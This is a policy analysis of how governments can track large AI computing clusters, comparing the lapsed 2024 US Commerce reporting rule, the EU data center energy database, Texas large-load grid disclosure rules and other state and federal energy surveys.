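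The act let BIS move quickly. BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline in Biden's order. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) connects the survey with a White House announcement that month that companies now had to report on their most powerful models and on large clusters. But BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning advanced models, so it could have missed the owner of a large cluster with no known plans of that kind. Even if its answers were correct, the survey could not show that it covered every large cluster.

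The answers are confidential. The only public hint of what BIS learned came almost eight months later, when it estimated in the Federal Register notice that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That is a wide range for an agency that had just surveyed the industry. BIS may have kept the estimate vague to protect what companies had told it, or it may not have decided how to count.

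When the survey went out, there may have been no clusters large enough to require reporting. In March 2024 Meta announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, among the largest that any company had publicly described. Each can do about 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits and 4.9 × 10^19 at 8 bits. Meta would not have had to report either cluster, because neither reaches the threshold in any number format that the H100 supports.

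### What companies and advocates said

Much of the industry's criticism was about workload. BIS expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months' work for one person. The Chamber and SIIA said their members would need more time. The Chamber wanted one report a year, and SIIA wanted one or two. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported quarterly notices and considered their cost minimal compared with the cost of training large models or running clusters.

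The workload objection is weak for clusters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's list of staff who would have to contribute includes people who build models, evaluate them and test them by attacking them. A report on a cluster's location, chips and network would need few of these people. Annual reports would be too slow. By SpaceX's figures, the power of Colossus 2 roughly quadrupled between autumn 2025 and June 2026, so an authority relying on last year's report could have underestimated it by the same factor.

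Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected that computing thresholds could miss strong models and burden open-source projects. ITIF, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), similarly asked for adjusted reporting for open-source models. These concerns are reasonable for the model threshold, since better algorithms can produce a strong model with less computing. They are weaker for a cluster threshold, because a cluster report describes hardware and the owner can make it without disclosing or restricting any model. An open-source developer that rents its computing would normally leave the cluster report to the owner.

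BIS and MIRI also disagreed about which way the thresholds should move. BIS expected more companies to cross them over time and noted that updates might limit the increase, which implies raising them. MIRI thought they might have to come down, because the computing needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that pace had held since October 2023, a cluster performing about 4 × 10^18 operations per second could now do what took 10^20 then. About 1,600 GB200s can provide that at 16 bits. Colossus 2, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, has about 15 times the capacity of the 2023 trigger. To follow a fixed level of capability, a government would have to cut the trigger to about a twenty-fifth and collect reports from many more owners, but it could raise the trigger tenfold if it only wanted to follow the biggest clusters. Encode, an advocacy group, wanted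 BIS to remain free to change both the thresholds and the questions, which makes sense while nobody knows which approach a government will need.

Several supporters wanted information from more sources than the company itself. Chaudhry's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposed a registry of clusters that met the 2023 reporting threshold, which would also list individual chips. Chip makers would report large purchases and identify the buyers, and owners would report large sales of used chips. Confidential reports from employees could expose facts that an employer had hidden. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also asked for a voluntary reporting channel for staff and third parties.

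Sales records would be particularly valuable for self-built clusters because they could point to one that its owner had not declared. Server assemblers would have to report their sales too, or the chips could often be traced only as far as the assemblers. Google is a harder case because it designs its own AI chips and uses many of them itself. For those chips, the records would have to come from its manufacturing partners.

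The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, called the proposal an abuse of emergency powers and wanted BIS to withdraw it. That overstates the legal case against the survey, since the act's power to collect information does not depend on a declared emergency. The objection is stronger against quarterly reporting with no end date, which looks more like regulation than a study of an industry. The Center for AI Policy supported the reports and wanted Congress to authorize them explicitly. A statute would have answered much of the objection and made the reporting duty harder for a new president to cancel.

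METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, praised the proposal in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) for giving the government a view of the largest clusters and models. It thought the rule would affect few organizations at the time, if any. Like SIIA and the Center for AI Policy, it wanted the filings to be sent by a more secure method than ordinary email.

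### The end of the rule

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, ending the duty to report clusters after less than 15 months. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. BIS never issued a final rule, and the quarterly reports never began.

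There appears to be no public notice formally withdrawing the proposal, and no public account of what BIS did with the survey answers. The Defense Production Act still restricts publication of the answers, so they will probably stay secret even if BIS has kept them. They would be of limited use now because BIS asked for them in January 2024, before Colossus 1 opened and before most of today's largest clusters existed.

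Even without Biden's order, a later president could send out a new survey under the same act, as long as Congress keeps renewing it. But the first attempt ended quickly, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a continuous record. Large sites take years to reach full size, so an authority that collects reports for only one year sees a small part of their growth.

### Proposals since 2025

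None of the main federal proposals since then would bring cluster reporting back. The closest substitutes were in export policy. A framework that BIS issued in January 2025 allowed companies to get more AI chips for data centers in most countries if they met security standards and accepted strict reporting rules, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration abandoned the framework that May. Commerce later drafted a worldwide export permit system in which approval would have depended partly on how much computing power the buyer wanted, PYMNTS reported. It withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Both measures were aimed at chips going abroad, so neither would have replaced reports on clusters that American companies build for themselves in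 the United States.

Trump's own order on frontier AI, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, invites developers to let the government test some models for cybersecurity risks before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) contrasts this voluntary arrangement with a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would require developers to give the National Security Agency their most capable models at least 21 days before release and to enter them in a public registry.

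Warner's bill would define those models by what they can do instead of how much computing went into them. That deals with Omaar's complaint that computing thresholds miss strong models, but it would not help an authority find clusters, because a cluster has no capabilities to test until someone has trained or installed a model on it.

The other bills also concern models and their developers. A House bill introduced in June 2026 would require certain model developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9477* (2026). The bill's title does not mention clusters. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan want independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill would give companies seven days to tell Commerce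 about certain dangerous incidents, PYMNTS reported. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would put the Energy Department in charge of approving advanced models.

Congress had no vote on AI regulation in sight in mid-September, according to St. George's *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (2026). The bills that would make companies report on the data centers themselves are mainly about energy, water and pollution, and they base the reporting threshold on electrical power. Warner's bill would start at 25 MW. A bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would start at 50 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

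## Reporting by energy use: the EU data center database

The European Union already has a reporting duty based on electrical power. Since 2024, operators of data centers there with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed IT power have had to report annually. This threshold is far below the 25 and 50 MW thresholds in the bills before Congress. It is enough power for only about 400 H100s, so any frontier cluster would exceed it. The EU introduced the duty to save energy and water and did not design it with AI in mind. But it applies to self-built clusters as well as to cloud providers, and it has led to a detailed public analysis of the first filings, which the 2023 US rule never produced.

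### Who has to report

The legal basis for the database is Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive, which the EU revised in September 2023. A directive tells the 27 member states what their national laws must achieve. This one requires them to make data center owners and operators publish information about energy performance, except for trade secrets and sites that serve only defense or civil protection. It also required the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to set up the database. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) contains the reporting form and applies directly in every member state. Operators file through a national scheme if their country has one, and otherwise directly to the database. Officials can read individual filings, but the public sees only totals and averages.

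The operator files, and who counts as the operator depends on how the site is used. The regulation covers three types of data center:

- An enterprise data center serves only the company that runs it.
- A colocation data center rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers.
- A co-hosting data center gives customers access to servers that the operator provides.

A company that trains AI models on a cluster it built itself would probably file as an enterprise operator. The form has no field for users, but an official could infer from that category that the operator is also the user. But if an AI developer puts its own chips in a building that a property developer runs, the property developer files as a colocation operator and does not have to name its tenant. If Colossus 1 were in Europe, SpaceX would have to report it, but its tenant, Anthropic, would not appear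 on the form.

The regulation is also unclear about what counts as one data center. An operator must file separately for each data center on a campus, but a single data center can also be a "group of structures", and the regulation gives no test for telling the two apart. Meta could have reported its five-building GB200 cluster as one data center of 150 MW or as five of 30 MW. Splitting the cluster might have avoided reporting under the 2023 US order, but not under the EU regulation, because each building is 60 times the threshold. An official would still have had to add up the five filings, and nothing on the form would have shown that the chips share a network.

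### A form about last year

The first filings were due on September 15, 2024. Later filings are due each May 15 and cover the previous calendar year. The time between a cluster's opening and its reporting deadline therefore ranges from less than five months, if it opens in late December, to more than 16 months, if it opens in early January. A company that worked as fast as xAI did on Colossus 1 could plan a cluster, build it and use it for a year before any official read about it. The form also has no questions about planned expansions.

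If installed IT power changed during the year, the operator reports a weighted average, which makes a growing cluster look smaller than it is. A site that had 200 MW for the first half of the year and 800 MW for the second would report 500 MW, and it could have grown beyond 800 MW by the filing deadline in May.

Operators must report the server and storage capacity in place on December 31 "of the reporting year". This is a drafting error, because elsewhere in the regulation the reporting year is the year in which the operator files, which would put that date seven months after the filing deadline. Operators presumably use the previous December 31.

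### Which fields bear on AI

The form has a short first part that identifies the data center and a second part with 24 indicators. Most of the indicators concern cooling, water, waste heat and renewable energy, and would help little with overseeing AI. The table lists the fields that would help at least somewhat.

| Field | What an official could learn about a cluster |
|---|---|
| Name, owner and operator | Whom to contact |
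| Municipality | Roughly where it is, but not the address |
| Type of data center | Whether the operator is also the user |
| Month and year of opening | When it started, but not when later stages opened |
| Installed IT power | A rough limit on how much it can compute |
| Energy used by IT equipment | How heavily the owner used it over the year |
| Computer room floor area | Together with power, whether the equipment is unusually dense |
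| Server capacity | Very little, because the score does not suit AI chips |
| Bandwidth and data traffic | Possibly, whether it has fast links to other buildings |

Installed IT power is the most useful of these. The European Commission defines it as the combined nominal power demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. If "nominal" means the manufacturer's rating, the total can be too high. For a cluster like Meta's, with each chip capped at about 80% of its maximum power, it could overstate the real draw by as much as a quarter. Operators who cannot determine installed power may report the maximum IT load that the building's power and cooling systems can support, which would make a half-empty building look full. They must indicate which figure they used.

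The energy figures would show whether a cluster is in use, but not whether its chips are training a model or answering users' questions. At full power all year, 100 MW of equipment would consume 876 gigawatt-hours. If the operator reported 700 gigawatt-hours, the average load was 80 MW.

The duty to report depends on the equipment inside the building, so a company cannot avoid it by generating its own power. Operators must measure energy at every supply, including generators. If Colossus 2 were in the EU, its owner would have had to report it even while it had no utility power. However, the 2024 form does not show clearly how much power comes from on-site turbines, because only backup generators have their own line.

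Power density could help an official identify likely AI sites. In the first reporting round, the median data center had 1,287 kW of IT power and the median computer room measured 1,593 square meters, which suggests roughly 0.8 kW per square meter. A room full of the newest AI chips would need many times that.

An AI overseer can't rely on the "ICT capacity for servers" field to measure AI computing capacity. The field adds up each server's score on SERT, a standard test of how much work a server does for the energy it uses. An operator without a test result can look up a value by the part number of the server's CPU, its general-purpose processor. But AI servers do most of their computing on separate chips, usually GPUs such as the H100. The consultants who reviewed the first filings for the Commission wrote that the score could not capture the performance of GPU-based servers. Operators also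 need to include only those servers they installed after the regulation took effect in June 2024.

The form does not reveal the type or number of chips, the operations per second they can perform, or which customers use them. The bandwidth into and out of the computer rooms is the closest it comes to describing a cluster's network. A company that trained one model across several buildings would need very fast links between them. If each building had its own filing, the reported bandwidth might be noticeably higher than that of an ordinary internet connection.

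### Who reported in the first round

The consulting firm EY and two research institutes, AIT and Borderstep, analyzed the first filings for the European Commission in *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). They estimated that the EU had 2,199 data centers and counted reports from 770 of them, or 35%. The table shows the seven countries with the most data centers.

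| Country | Estimated data centers | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| All 27 countries | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Outside Germany the share was 25%. Cyprus, Czechia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no reports. The consultants left out Estonia's three data centers because their figures were given as ranges. They counted the reports on June 20, 2025, nine months after the deadline, and some were still arriving that month. The share that reported on time may therefore be far below 35%.

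Some of the reasons given would not excuse the owner of a self-built cluster. Colocation operators, who sent in 54% of the reports, often cannot see what their customers' servers are doing, and their contracts may forbid them to share what they do know, whereas a company that runs its own cluster has all of this information. Other reasons apply to everyone. The Irish authorities had trouble setting up a system to collect the data, and many operators ran into technical faults, especially when uploading reports on several sites at once. In a workshop poll of 71 people, 75% rated the reporting scheme difficult or fairly difficult. Still, the work seems modest. In a very small survey of operators, about 40% finished in under two hours and another 40% needed more than eight. The 2024 US proposal could have taken each company 333 hours a year.

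A more basic obstacle was that nobody had a list of the data centers that should report. The Commission sent reminders through industry associations because it could not identify every operator itself.

### How uncertain the 35% is

No member state could tell the consultants how many data centers it has. They relied mainly on Data Center Map, a commercial directory in which operators choose whether to list themselves, and added information from other sources and industry associations. The resulting reporting rate could be wrong in either direction. The 2,199 data centers probably include some under 500 kW, which most countries did not require to report, and this makes the rate look too low. But the directory mainly covers data centers that look for customers. A company that builds a cluster for its own use has no reason to advertise it, so the list could be missing the kind of site that matters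 most here, and the reporting rate for those sites is unknown.

Germany's estimated reporting rate depends on the source for the total number of data centers. In one place the consultants use 456, which gives a rate of 73%. In another they use 529, from a different directory, which would give 63%.

The 770 also include data centers that did not have to report because they were below the 500 kW threshold. The consultants put these at 21% of the total, but their breakdown by size shows only 101 such sites, or 13%, and another 72 whose size is missing. The 21% seems to combine most of those two groups. About 600 of the reports came from data centers known to be above the threshold. The consultants' conclusion describes 35% as the share of "eligible" data centers that reported, but they did not have a count of eligible data centers.

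### Germany's stricter rules

Member states can require more than the EU does. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 applies to data centers of 300 kW or more, which helps explain why 57 of the 101 smallest data centers in the count are German. EUDCA, the European data center association, advises operators that they need to know both national and EU requirements.

German reports were late, but they had few gaps. All of them had an entry for waste heat temperature, compared with 51% of French reports, and 98.5% of German reports gave a usable figure for installed IT power. The European Commission's consultants don't explain the difference, but the German system may have required operators to fill in every field. Some national systems reject impossible values as the operator types them, whereas the EU's own software had no automatic checks in the first round. A country that wanted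 to know about AI chips could probably add a question to its national form faster than the EU could change the common one.

### Data quality

In the first round, operators were allowed to leave out 11 of the energy and water indicators if they could not measure them. Installed IT power was not one of the 11, but about 6% of reports had no usable figure for it.

The consultants first checked whether pairs of numbers were compatible. For example, a data center's computing equipment cannot use more energy than the whole site, and 99.1% of the reports passed that check. Simon Hinterholzer of Borderstep mentioned the failures in Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* and said some data were so poor that they needed correcting. The consultants also checked whether installed power in kilowatts was smaller than annual energy use in kilowatt-hours. About 21 of 756 data centers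 failed this check, which happens only if a year's reported energy would run the equipment at full power for less than an hour.

A second set of tests looked for values outside a realistic range.

| Measure | Share judged reliable | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| IT power per square meter | 88.4% | Zero or far too low |
| Full-load hours per year | 68.7% | Below 50 or above 8,760 |
| Total energy divided by IT energy | 86.1% | Missing or far too high |
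| Water use per unit of IT energy | 93.5% | Missing or far too high |

One data center reported 0.0048 kW per square meter, which is about one small LED bulb for each square meter. Full-load hours are the hours the equipment would have to run at full power to use the reported energy, and a year has only 8,760 hours. This measure had the worst result, and it combines power and energy, the two numbers that would be most useful for overseeing AI.

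The consultants judged 76.8% of the data centers reliable overall, which they round to "around 80%" in their conclusion. It is unclear how they calculated the 76.8%, because the overall figure could not exceed the 68.7% for full-load hours if a data center had to pass all four tests. The tests also check only whether the numbers are plausible. A company that reported half its actual power, energy, water and floor area would still pass all four, because the ratios would stay the same.

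Unit errors may have greatly affected the averages. Average installed IT power was 17,075 kW, but the average energy use of IT equipment corresponds to a constant load of about 1,760 kW, which would mean that Europe's data centers used about a tenth of their installed IT power. The medians give a more believable figure of about half. In Germany, where the data had fewer gaps, average installed power was 2,931 kW.

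The consultants list confusion over units among the likely causes of odd values. If the operator of a 5 MW data center entered its power in watts instead of kilowatts, the database would show 5 GW and the EU average would rise by about 7 MW. Two such mistakes would account for nearly the whole difference between the German and EU averages. An official would quickly notice a 5 GW data center, since nobody has built one. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a 150 MW cluster entered as "150" in a field meant for kilowatts would be listed among the smallest data centers in Europe.

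### Later rounds and the 2026 changes

Two more reporting deadlines have since passed, in May 2025 and May 2026. Hinterholzer expected participation and data quality to improve after the first round. That seems likely, since the systems had been tried out and operators could no longer skip the 11 indicators, but there does not appear to be a published reporting rate for either year. The European Commission has an online dashboard for the totals, which must include the number of data centers that reported in each country. Even a higher count would not give a reliable rate without a better estimate of how many should have reported.

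The Commission has also been revising the form as part of a plan to give each data center a public energy label. A March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), would have the database warn operators about inconsistent entries. It would also let operators report a data center before it opens, using the values they expect after two years of operation. Those forecasts would be useful to an overseer, but reporting them would be voluntary, and a company that wanted to keep a project quiet would not report them.

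The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), part of the same draft, sets out the detailed changes to the form. One change would help an AI overseer by requiring operators to report separately all energy from generators or other non-renewable sources on the site, including those in everyday use. An official could then see if a cluster ran mainly on its own gas turbines.

Two other changes would make the form less useful for this purpose. Operators would give a region instead of a municipality, which leaves a larger area to search. They would also stop reporting bandwidth and data traffic, the only clue to fast links between buildings. The Commission says the label does not need the traffic figures and some operators found them hard to supply, which makes sense for an energy database.

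The draft did not add a question about chips, but it scheduled a review by March 2029 that would consider indicators for the energy performance of computing equipment and auditing of the reported data. The Commission published a revised draft on July 2, according to *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* by the law firm Linklaters. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) followed on September 21. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

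### What an official could learn about a frontier cluster

If Meta had built its cluster of 83,000 GB200s in Europe and filled in the 2024 form perfectly, an official would know that Meta owned and operated it for its own use, which municipality it was in and when it opened. The official would also know that it had about 150 MW of installed IT power and how much energy it had used the year before. The power figure would be more accurate than an outside estimate, though perhaps more than a year old.

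The official would still have to guess which chips the cluster used. A guess of GB200s would give the correct capacity, 2.1 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second. But 150 MW could also supply about 118,000 H100s, which can do only 1.2 × 10^20. If Meta had instead installed ordinary servers for Facebook and Instagram, the filing might look much the same, apart from a lower power density. Even a perfect filing would therefore justify only asking Meta which chips it had installed, unless the cluster was so large or so small that the official could tell whether it exceeded a limit on computing capacity without knowing the type of chip. The filing would also not include which models Meta was training there or how much the cluster would grow.

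The filings from the first round are much less informative. They describe 2023, before most of the world's largest current clusters existed. Only 55 of the 770 data centers reported more than 10 MW, including 22 in Germany, 16 in France and four in Ireland. The Netherlands had one, but the consultants' breakdown gives no size for 31 of its 85 reports, so another large site could be among them.

An official with access to every filing could have read those 55 filings and the 72 that gave no size in a few days, then called the operators. Officials had no filings for the other 1,400 or so data centers that the consultants think exist, and no complete list of their operators. The database could not show whether any of them held a large AI cluster, so officials would have had to look for one in the same permits, news reports and satellite images that outsiders use.

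## What US states require large electricity users to disclose

Operators who ignored the EU's form still had electricity, but a US state can refuse to connect a company to the public grid until it answers the state's questions, as Texas now does. A company that wants several hundred megawatts from the grid has to request them, often years before its cluster opens. Texas lawmakers wanted to keep the grid reliable and avoid building expensive power lines for customers who never turn up, not to oversee AI.

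### Senate Bill 6 and its 75 MW trigger

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (Senate Bill 6), which became law in 2025, orders the Public Utility Commission of Texas to set standards for connecting large loads, meaning electricity customers whose demand exceeds a threshold. The commission had to set the threshold at 75 MW unless it found that a lower one was necessary. The standards apply to anyone who requests a new or bigger connection if the total load at a single site would exceed the threshold, so a company should not be able to avoid them by splitting one site's demand into several small requests. They would not apply to a data center that is already connected and isn't expanding, because it has no request to make.

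The Texas threshold of 75 MW includes cooling and other overhead. If overhead adds 20% to 40%, the computing equipment gets 54 to 63 MW, enough for about 30,000 to 35,000 of the GB200 chips in Meta's cluster. At 16 bits, those chips could do roughly 7 to 9 × 10^19 operations per second, slightly less than the 2023 US trigger. A GB200 cluster on one site that met the 2023 trigger at 16 bits would therefore also exceed the Texas threshold. At 8 bits, 36 MW for computing equipment would be enough to meet the 2023 trigger, and the site would be below the Texas threshold.

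The standards also cover only the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state. They exclude one of the state's largest self-built sites, the data center Meta is building in El Paso, because El Paso is on a different grid.

### What a customer must disclose

Senate Bill 6 requires four main kinds of information from a customer, besides the size of the connection it wants.

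| Disclosure | What it could tell an AI overseer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Site control | Where the project would be, and who owns or leases the land | The name may be that of a subsidiary or a property developer |
| Similar requests | Whether the customer is asking for the same power elsewhere in Texas | The customer may leave out or anonymize sensitive details |
| Backup generation | A rough lower limit on the site's generating equipment | Applies only if the generators can supply at least half the site's demand |
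| Financial commitment | How serious the customer is | Says nothing about what the customer will install |

The question about similar requests addresses double counting. Suppose a company plans one 500 MW cluster and requests power at three Texas sites, intending to build at whichever gets a connection first. The three requests add up to 1,500 MW. The company must tell each utility that it has a similar request pending elsewhere if approval of that other request would make it change, delay or withdraw its request to the utility. ERCOT could then discount the total, although anonymized details would make it harder to match the three requests. The company would not have to disclose a fourth request in Oklahoma, because the duty covers only requests in Texas.

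Customers must disclose backup generators so that ERCOT can order them to switch to their own power, or use less, when the grid is close to failing. Generators count only if they cannot send power to the grid and can together supply at least 50% of the site's demand. Some of the largest AI sites may have too little backup power to reach that threshold.

A customer can show financial commitment in several ways, such as paying a deposit for each megawatt or contributing to construction costs. It must also pay at least $100,000 for the first study of how its demand would affect the transmission network, and pay again if it later asks for more capacity.

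These disclosures do not identify AI clusters. The same questions apply to a steel mill or a cryptocurrency mine of the same size, and the customer does not have to disclose its chips, its network or the company that will use the computers. The customer submits its answers to the utility, which may share them only with the commission and ERCOT.

### The commission's rule of September 2026

The commission adopted its connection standards on September 18, 2026. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that they are softer than the commission's March draft. According to *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026), the commission dropped a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt and set the study fee at a flat $100,000, the lowest amount Senate Bill 6 allows. The dropped fee would have been $50 million for a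 1 GW site.

The commission also gave customers longer to start using their power. A customer can now fall up to 24 months behind its connection schedule before its utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT. The utility then deducts any unpaid bills from the customer's deposit and returns the rest. Under the March draft, a customer that withdrew or missed its milestones by more than six months would have lost 80% of the deposit left after costs, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

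The softer terms make the disclosures less useful as evidence of what companies will build. A company that expects to get its deposit back can reserve capacity it may not need, but the prospect of losing most of the deposit would give it a strong reason to request only the power it needs. Two years is also about six times as long as xAI says it took to build Colossus 1, so an official who saw 500 MW reserved for a site could not assume that a cluster had been or would be built there.

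### Group studies and the governor's audit

On June 18, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a new way for ERCOT to study requests for electricity (*PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers*, 2026). ERCOT will study many large projects together, starting with a group called Batch Zero. It must first separate the projects it has already studied enough from those that need further study in this batch and those that must wait for a later one. According to Sharma Frank, who writes a newsletter on energy policy, applicants attest that they meet the conditions, and ERCOT can demand documents and verify the attestations at any time.

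Governor Greg Abbott then brought the checking forward. In a letter of August 3, Abbott (2026) ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process before letting any more of them advance. Each project must disclose:

- who owns it and who holds controlling interests in it
- its expected peak demand and annual electricity use
- any on-site generation it is building or buying, and of what type
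- its water use and cooling technology
- the public subsidies it gets or expects, and what it does to limit noise and other harm to neighbors.

The first four would be useful to an AI overseer. Ownership is especially valuable because, as The Texas Tribune (2026) found, technology companies often use shell companies to keep their names out of public filings. For a leased building, however, the answer might name only the landlord, and Abbott did not specify how much of its corporate structure a project has to reveal. Knowing the cooling technology would help an official choose the right method for estimating power from satellite images and avoid the kind of mistake Epoch AI made at Microsoft's Fairwater site.

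Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* describes how ERCOT verifies the answers from the roughly 300 projects in Batch Zero, about 90% of which are data centers. Developers must prove that they control the site, produce purchase orders or delivery schedules for machinery that takes months or years to obtain, and have posted a financial commitment of $50,000 per megawatt. ERCOT staff visit sites that are due to connect soon. A project that fails to respond or provides materially false information loses its place in Batch Zero, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026).

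The purchase orders and site visits are better evidence of when a site will open than anything on the EU's form. But the orders are probably for electrical equipment, and an official would need the chip orders to know how much a cluster could compute.

ERCOT also planned to question projects between 25 and 75 MW. It estimated their total demand at 8,766 MW, which means between 117 and 351 projects. Developers had submitted about 205 GW for Batch Zero, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). Lowering the reporting threshold to 25 MW might therefore double the number of projects required to report while adding only about 4% to the capacity covered. The lower threshold would matter more to an AI overseer than to a grid operator, because more efficient chips will let companies fit the same computing power into smaller sites.

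ERCOT hoped to file its audit reports by December 10, 2026. When Gibson Dunn described the plan in August, ERCOT was still due to deliver the Batch Zero study results by April 9, 2027.

### Why the queue is not a count of clusters

In October 2025, ERCOT had requests for about 205 GW of large loads. (The Batch Zero figure is the same but covers a different set of projects.) *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reports that the queue had reached 438 GW by June 2026, almost 90% of it for data centers. By August it was 474 GW.

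That is more than five times the highest demand ERCOT has ever recorded, and roughly the average electricity demand of the whole United States. Data centers account for about 427 GW of it, 27 times the installed IT power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's worldwide database. Chip makers would need many years to produce enough chips to fill that many data centers. Inside Climate News reports that regulators and people in the industry suspect much of the demand is speculative.

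Requests rose by 233 GW between October and June, more than any construction boom could explain. A request costs little compared with a data center, and a place in the queue is valuable if power is scarce, so developers have reason to apply before they have a tenant or even a firm plan. A long queue gives other developers a reason to apply early too.

Far fewer projects are close to being connected. While about 1,800 were waiting, ERCOT expected six large loads in its August 2026 stability assessment, one of the later steps before connection, and said 17 might qualify for November's. Some of the six might not have been AI clusters, and passing the assessment would not have given any of them permission to start drawing power.

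The Texas Tribune found at least 248 planned data centers in Texas, partly by combining private companies' databases, because the state does not publicly track them. Neither 248 nor 1,800 is a reliable count of future clusters, because private databases miss projects that developers have kept quiet, and the queue includes duplicates and projects that will never get funding.

The queue can still serve as a list of places to watch. An official overseeing AI could pick out requests for more than, say, 300 MW, check which developers control their land and have ordered equipment, and buy satellite images of those sites. Unlike Epoch AI's researchers, the official would know the location from the start, as long as the cluster will use the grid.

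### Data centers that are already running

Customers provide most of the information required by Senate Bill 6 when they ask for power, so the law reveals little about existing sites. Texas has surveyed the operators of those sites, but most have not replied.

Texas's water agency sends an annual survey that operators must answer by law. It asks about water use and whether the site generates its own power. In January 2026 the agency sent it to 341 data center operators, and by August 26 only about 30% had responded, according to Inside Climate News' *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*. Officials could not tell how many of the others had ignored the survey and how many had never received it, because Texas has no complete list of operators or their addresses. The EU had the same trouble and got a similar response rate.

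The water agency and the utility commission jointly ran a second survey that is closer to what an AI overseer would want. It covered electricity demand and whether each site used the grid or had its own source, such as a gas-fired plant. The Texas Tribune reported that only 28 companies had answered by June 2026, for 92 facilities. The agencies reopened the survey for ten days in July and ended up with responses for 155 facilities. About three-quarters were data centers, and two-thirds of the respondents were already operating.

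Inside Climate News describes this second survey as voluntary, but Abbott treats it in his letter as a legal duty under the state budget and cites the poor response as a reason for the audit. The survey and the audit had different results because an operator with a working connection loses little by ignoring a survey, while a developer that ignores the audit loses its place in the queue.

In June 2026 Abbott also called for annual reporting of electricity and water use by data centers, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. The legislature next meets in regular session in January 2027. Annual reporting would fill the largest gap in the Texas system for sites on the grid, but the state would first need to identify the data centers. Utilities could help, since they know which large customers they serve.

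### New Jersey, Pennsylvania and California

New Jersey, Pennsylvania and California passed disclosure laws in 2026. New Jersey's law provides for reports on energy and water use twice a year, and Pennsylvania's provides for annual reports on energy use.

Unlike connection requests, regular reports of energy use cover only electricity that a site has already used. They therefore cannot include a project that exists only on paper, but an official learns about a cluster only after it has started running. At fast-growing sites, an annual total hides growth during the year, whereas two half-yearly totals would show a jump from one to the next. An official could not tell from either whether the operator had added chips or used the existing ones more heavily, unless the operator also had to report installed IT power, as in the EU.

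A May 2026 order from Pennsylvania's utility commission includes a provision for utilities to keep public information on large-load connection requests and the status of the related studies, according to PA Environment Daily (2026). Texas keeps customer-specific information confidential. A public list of requests could help researchers decide where to look, even if it left out customers' names.

### Federal surveys and bills

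The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, runs mandatory surveys of the electricity industry, but they were not designed to find data centers. Utilities report their annual sales on Form EIA-861 by broad class of customer, such as residential, commercial and industrial, so a single cluster's consumption can't be separated from the total. Owners of power plants with a capacity of at least 1 MW report their generators on Form EIA-860, which could reveal turbines beside a data center. However, the form covers only plants where the generators or the facility they serve are connected to the grid.

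In early 2024, the EIA ordered cryptocurrency miners, one group of large computing users, to report their electricity use every month, using an emergency procedure to skip the normal public comment period. A Texas trade group and a mining company sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the survey. Within weeks, the EIA dropped it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was mainly about the procedure, so it does not prove that the agency lacks the power to survey data centers. In 2026, the agency started more cautiously, with voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia.

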